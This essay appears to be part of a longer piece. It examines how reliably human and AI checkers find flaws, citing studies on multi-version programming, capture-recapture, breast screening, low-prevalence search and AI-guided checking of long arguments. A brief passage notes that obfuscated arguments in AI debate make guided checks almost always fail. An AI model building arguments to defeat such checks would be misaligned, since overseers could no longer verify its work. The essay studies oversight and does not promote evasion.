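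The chance that a programmer fixes a hidden defect can vary widely between tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python functions. Two of each person's six tasks contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 percent), but the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. At the 8 percent rate, ten programmers working independently would all fail to fix the defect 43 percent of the time.

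### Misses that coincide

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority's output, so that the others would override any one program's mistake. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases.

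Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 test cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two test cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

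The experiment examined mistakes people made when writing programs. Several checkers would probably also miss a case that several writers forgot, but the experiment did not test this.

Breast screening offers some direct evidence about checkers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the scans first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and it had correctly flagged the other 13, but the radiologists dismissed those flags. The two readings were not independent, because the radiologists could see the AI's marks.

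Asking the same AI model many times may add even less. Pandit and colleagues had a small open-weight model quickly mark the steps of olympiad solutions up to 16 times and took a majority vote, which was hardly better than a single quick attempt. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. A majority vote also discards any flaw found in only a few attempts. Now that AI has made programs cheap to write, people have begun to experiment again with writing many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

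Checkers with different strengths can do much better. If one mathematician catches 80 percent of faulty calculations but 10 percent of misused citations, and a colleague has the opposite strengths, together they would catch 82 percent of either kind. That compares with 57.5 percent overall for two people with the same strengths, and with the 70 percent in the first column of the table.

Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, attribute such differences among mathematicians to their background knowledge and preferences, but give no figure for how much a second or third expert adds. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011) reports that one common strategy for reading a published proof is to rely on the authority of others who have read it, which reduces the benefit of having more readers. If ten people vouch for a proof but seven of them are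 relying on the other three, only three people have checked it.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws two reviewers have both missed. If the first reviewer finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

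N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so we guess that those 10 are half of all the flaws, which gives a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about four remain unfound.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are harder, the estimate is too low, because the overlap consists mostly of easy ones. If each reviewer has, as before, an 80 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy flaws and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, each will find 45 on average, and about 32.5 will be on both lists. The formula then estimates that there are 62 flaws in total. The reviewers have found 57 or 58 between them, so they would think that about five were left when the true number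 is over 40.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on software requirements with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. They compared several versions of the formula, including some that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5 to 16 percent, but individual estimates varied widely. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* reports that estimates for another set of requirements were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

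In an older variant, flaws are planted before the review. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted flaws and four real ones, the four are presumably about 80 percent of the real flaws, so there should be five in total. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted flaws are much easier to find than real ones, which would again make the estimate too low.

Capture-recapture is useful for a program with dozens of bugs or an audit contest with many entrants. It doesn't help with an argument whose single flaw neither reviewer has found, because both reviewers' lists of flaws are empty and the formula divides zero by zero.

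### What length does to false alarms and cost

Even a careful checker flags some sound steps, and will usually flag more of them in a longer argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and a checker has an 80 percent chance of flagging the flawed step and a 1 percent chance of flagging each sound one. On average, the checker would make 0.8 correct flags and about ten false ones, so only about 7 percent of the flags would be correct. With the same checker and a single flaw, the figure would be about 45 percent for an argument of 100 steps and less than 1 percent for one of 10,000.

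A false alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic for older AI models. When GPT-5 checked the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, it caught 79 percent of the incorrect steps but also rejected nearly 6 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, an argument of 1,000 steps with one flaw would produce about 56 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 73 would identify the real flaw.

A supervisor can remove most false alarms by requiring two checkers to agree. If the two in the first example are independent, they will both flag a given sound step once in 10,000 times, and a step they both flag is the flaw 86 percent of the time. But the chance that both flag the real flaw is 64 percent, down from 80 percent for one checker. If each has a 10 percent chance of finding a hard flaw, the chance that both find it is 1 percent. Their false alarms probably coincide more often than they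 would if the checkers were independent, since a sound step that looks odd to one expert may look odd to another.

The annotators in *Hard2Verify* needed nearly ten minutes a step. At that pace, one reader would need about 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, to check 1,000 steps, and five independent readers would need 800 hours in total. A long argument may take more time per step because the reader has to look things up in distant passages.

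Checkers who read faster save money but may miss more flaws. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time surely went into making the repair, so the comparison does not show that another five minutes would have helped on the unsuccessful tasks.

### Rare flaws and tired readers

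The formulas so far treat p as fixed, but people find a smaller share of flaws when flaws are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists who specialise in breast imaging. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, where only about one scan in 100 showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the 50 cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

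The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The second was an experiment that didn't affect any patient's treatment, which should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything. They also gave fewer false alarms in normal work (20 percent) than in the experiment (27 percent), although this difference could be due to chance.

People seem to miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The effect was no smaller among professionals than among novices. Effects were larger in smaller studies, which may mean the published average is too high.

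This reluctance is hard to overcome. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

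These experiments used pictures, and checking an inference is a different task. But *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that something similar happens with code. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the AI agent's program had visibly failed its tests in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, though 11 cases are few. The programmers were usually confident even when they left the defect in place, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases.

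People who monitor something for a rare signal detect fewer signals as the watch goes on, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Reviewers in the five-file code review experiment also found one of the two bugs less often when it was in the last file. But Dissanayake's programmers fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. Feedback or practice evidently outweighed any tiredness.

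Someone who reads 1,000 steps for one flaw faces both problems for weeks. A supervisor could add known flaws to keep readers alert, and could also divide the work. Giving each of ten people 100 consecutive steps would reduce fatigue, but none of them would notice a conflict between step 40 and step 900 because no one would read both.

### Unaided search and guided checking

A hint much vaguer than an exact location may be enough to help a reader find a flaw. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined 84 breast cancers that were visible on chest scans. The radiologists who first read the scans had reported 36 percent of them. Three radiologists who reread scans knowing that the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer reached accuracies of 81 to 90 percent. Accuracy is not quite the same as the share of cancers found, and the first readers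 were not looking for breast cancer. Still, knowing to look for cancer in the breast seems to have made a large difference.

In a fully guided check, an AI system or an opponent in a debate names a suspect step and a human rules on it. The check succeeds only if the pointer is right and the human then rules correctly:

success = chance that the pointer is right × chance that the human rules correctly

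The same product appears in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how American authorities could find mistakes in food-assistance payments. It assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80 percent of those, so 64 percent of the detectable errors are corrected.

The next table compares the two methods for an argument of about 1,000 steps with one flaw.

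| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reader finds the flaw in a short text | 20% | 35% | 65% | Measured |
| Share of that success that remains at 1,000 steps | 25% | 50% | 100% | Guess |
| Unaided search succeeds | 5% | 18% | 65% | Product of the rows above |
| Pointer names the flawed step | 40% | 65% | 94% | Measured, mostly on shorter texts |
| Human rules correctly on that step | 50% | 80% | 95% | Low value measured, others guesses |
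| Guided check succeeds | 20% | 52% | 89% | Product of the two rows above |

The low and high values for an unaided reader are the rounded detection rates for the missing check and the SQL injection in the holiday experiment. The middle value is close to the results for medical reviewers and for Dissanayake's programmers. The second row matters a great deal, but it has the least support because nobody has measured how much of this success remains in a text of 1,000 steps.

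The low pointer value comes from the test of AI checkers on machine-learning papers (with ten suggestions allowed), the middle value from the test on First Proof submissions, and the high value from the test on scientific code. The 50 percent for human rulings comes from the programmers who rejected about half of the false assertions about code. The other two values for human rulings are guesses, because the studies of experts ruling on reported errors did not measure the experts' accuracy.

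The guided check does better in every column and takes far less time. Judging ten flagged steps at ten minutes each takes under two hours. Five unaided readers with the middle value would find the flaw 62 percent of the time if they were independent, after 800 hours of work. With the middle values for the human, the pointer needs to be right only 22 percent of the time for the guided check to match one unaided reader. The rarity of flaws may also affect guided checkers less, since flaws are much more common among flagged steps than among all steps.

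The columns are not matched pairs, however, because an excellent reader can still beat a mediocre pointer. All the pointer values come from honest mistakes or from flaws that researchers planted. In an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, where even the honest debater can only guess, the pointer is right one time in 1,000, so the guided check almost never succeeds. An unaided reader would probably do badly too, since the unaided values come from flaws that nobody designed to resist a search.

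Guided checking can also lead a supervisor to reject sound arguments. The programmers who judged assertions rejected 26 percent of the correct ones. If a judge made that mistake independently on each of ten false alarms, the judge would uphold at least one 95 percent of the time. Even with a 5 percent error rate, the judge would reject a sound argument with ten false alarms 40 percent of the time. An opponent who defends the flagged steps might reduce this error, but we can only guess by how much.

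A supervisor can combine a guided check with one unaided reading. With the middle values, the two would together find the flaw about 60 percent of the time if they failed independently. In the simulation of food-assistance payments, ordinary reviewers examined only the cases that AI had not flagged, so a flagged error that a reviewer failed to correct got no second look. Reviewers can miss flagged errors in practice too, as the radiologists did when they dismissed 13 correctly flagged cancers. The unaided reader should therefore also read the steps that a judge has cleared, without being told about the flags.
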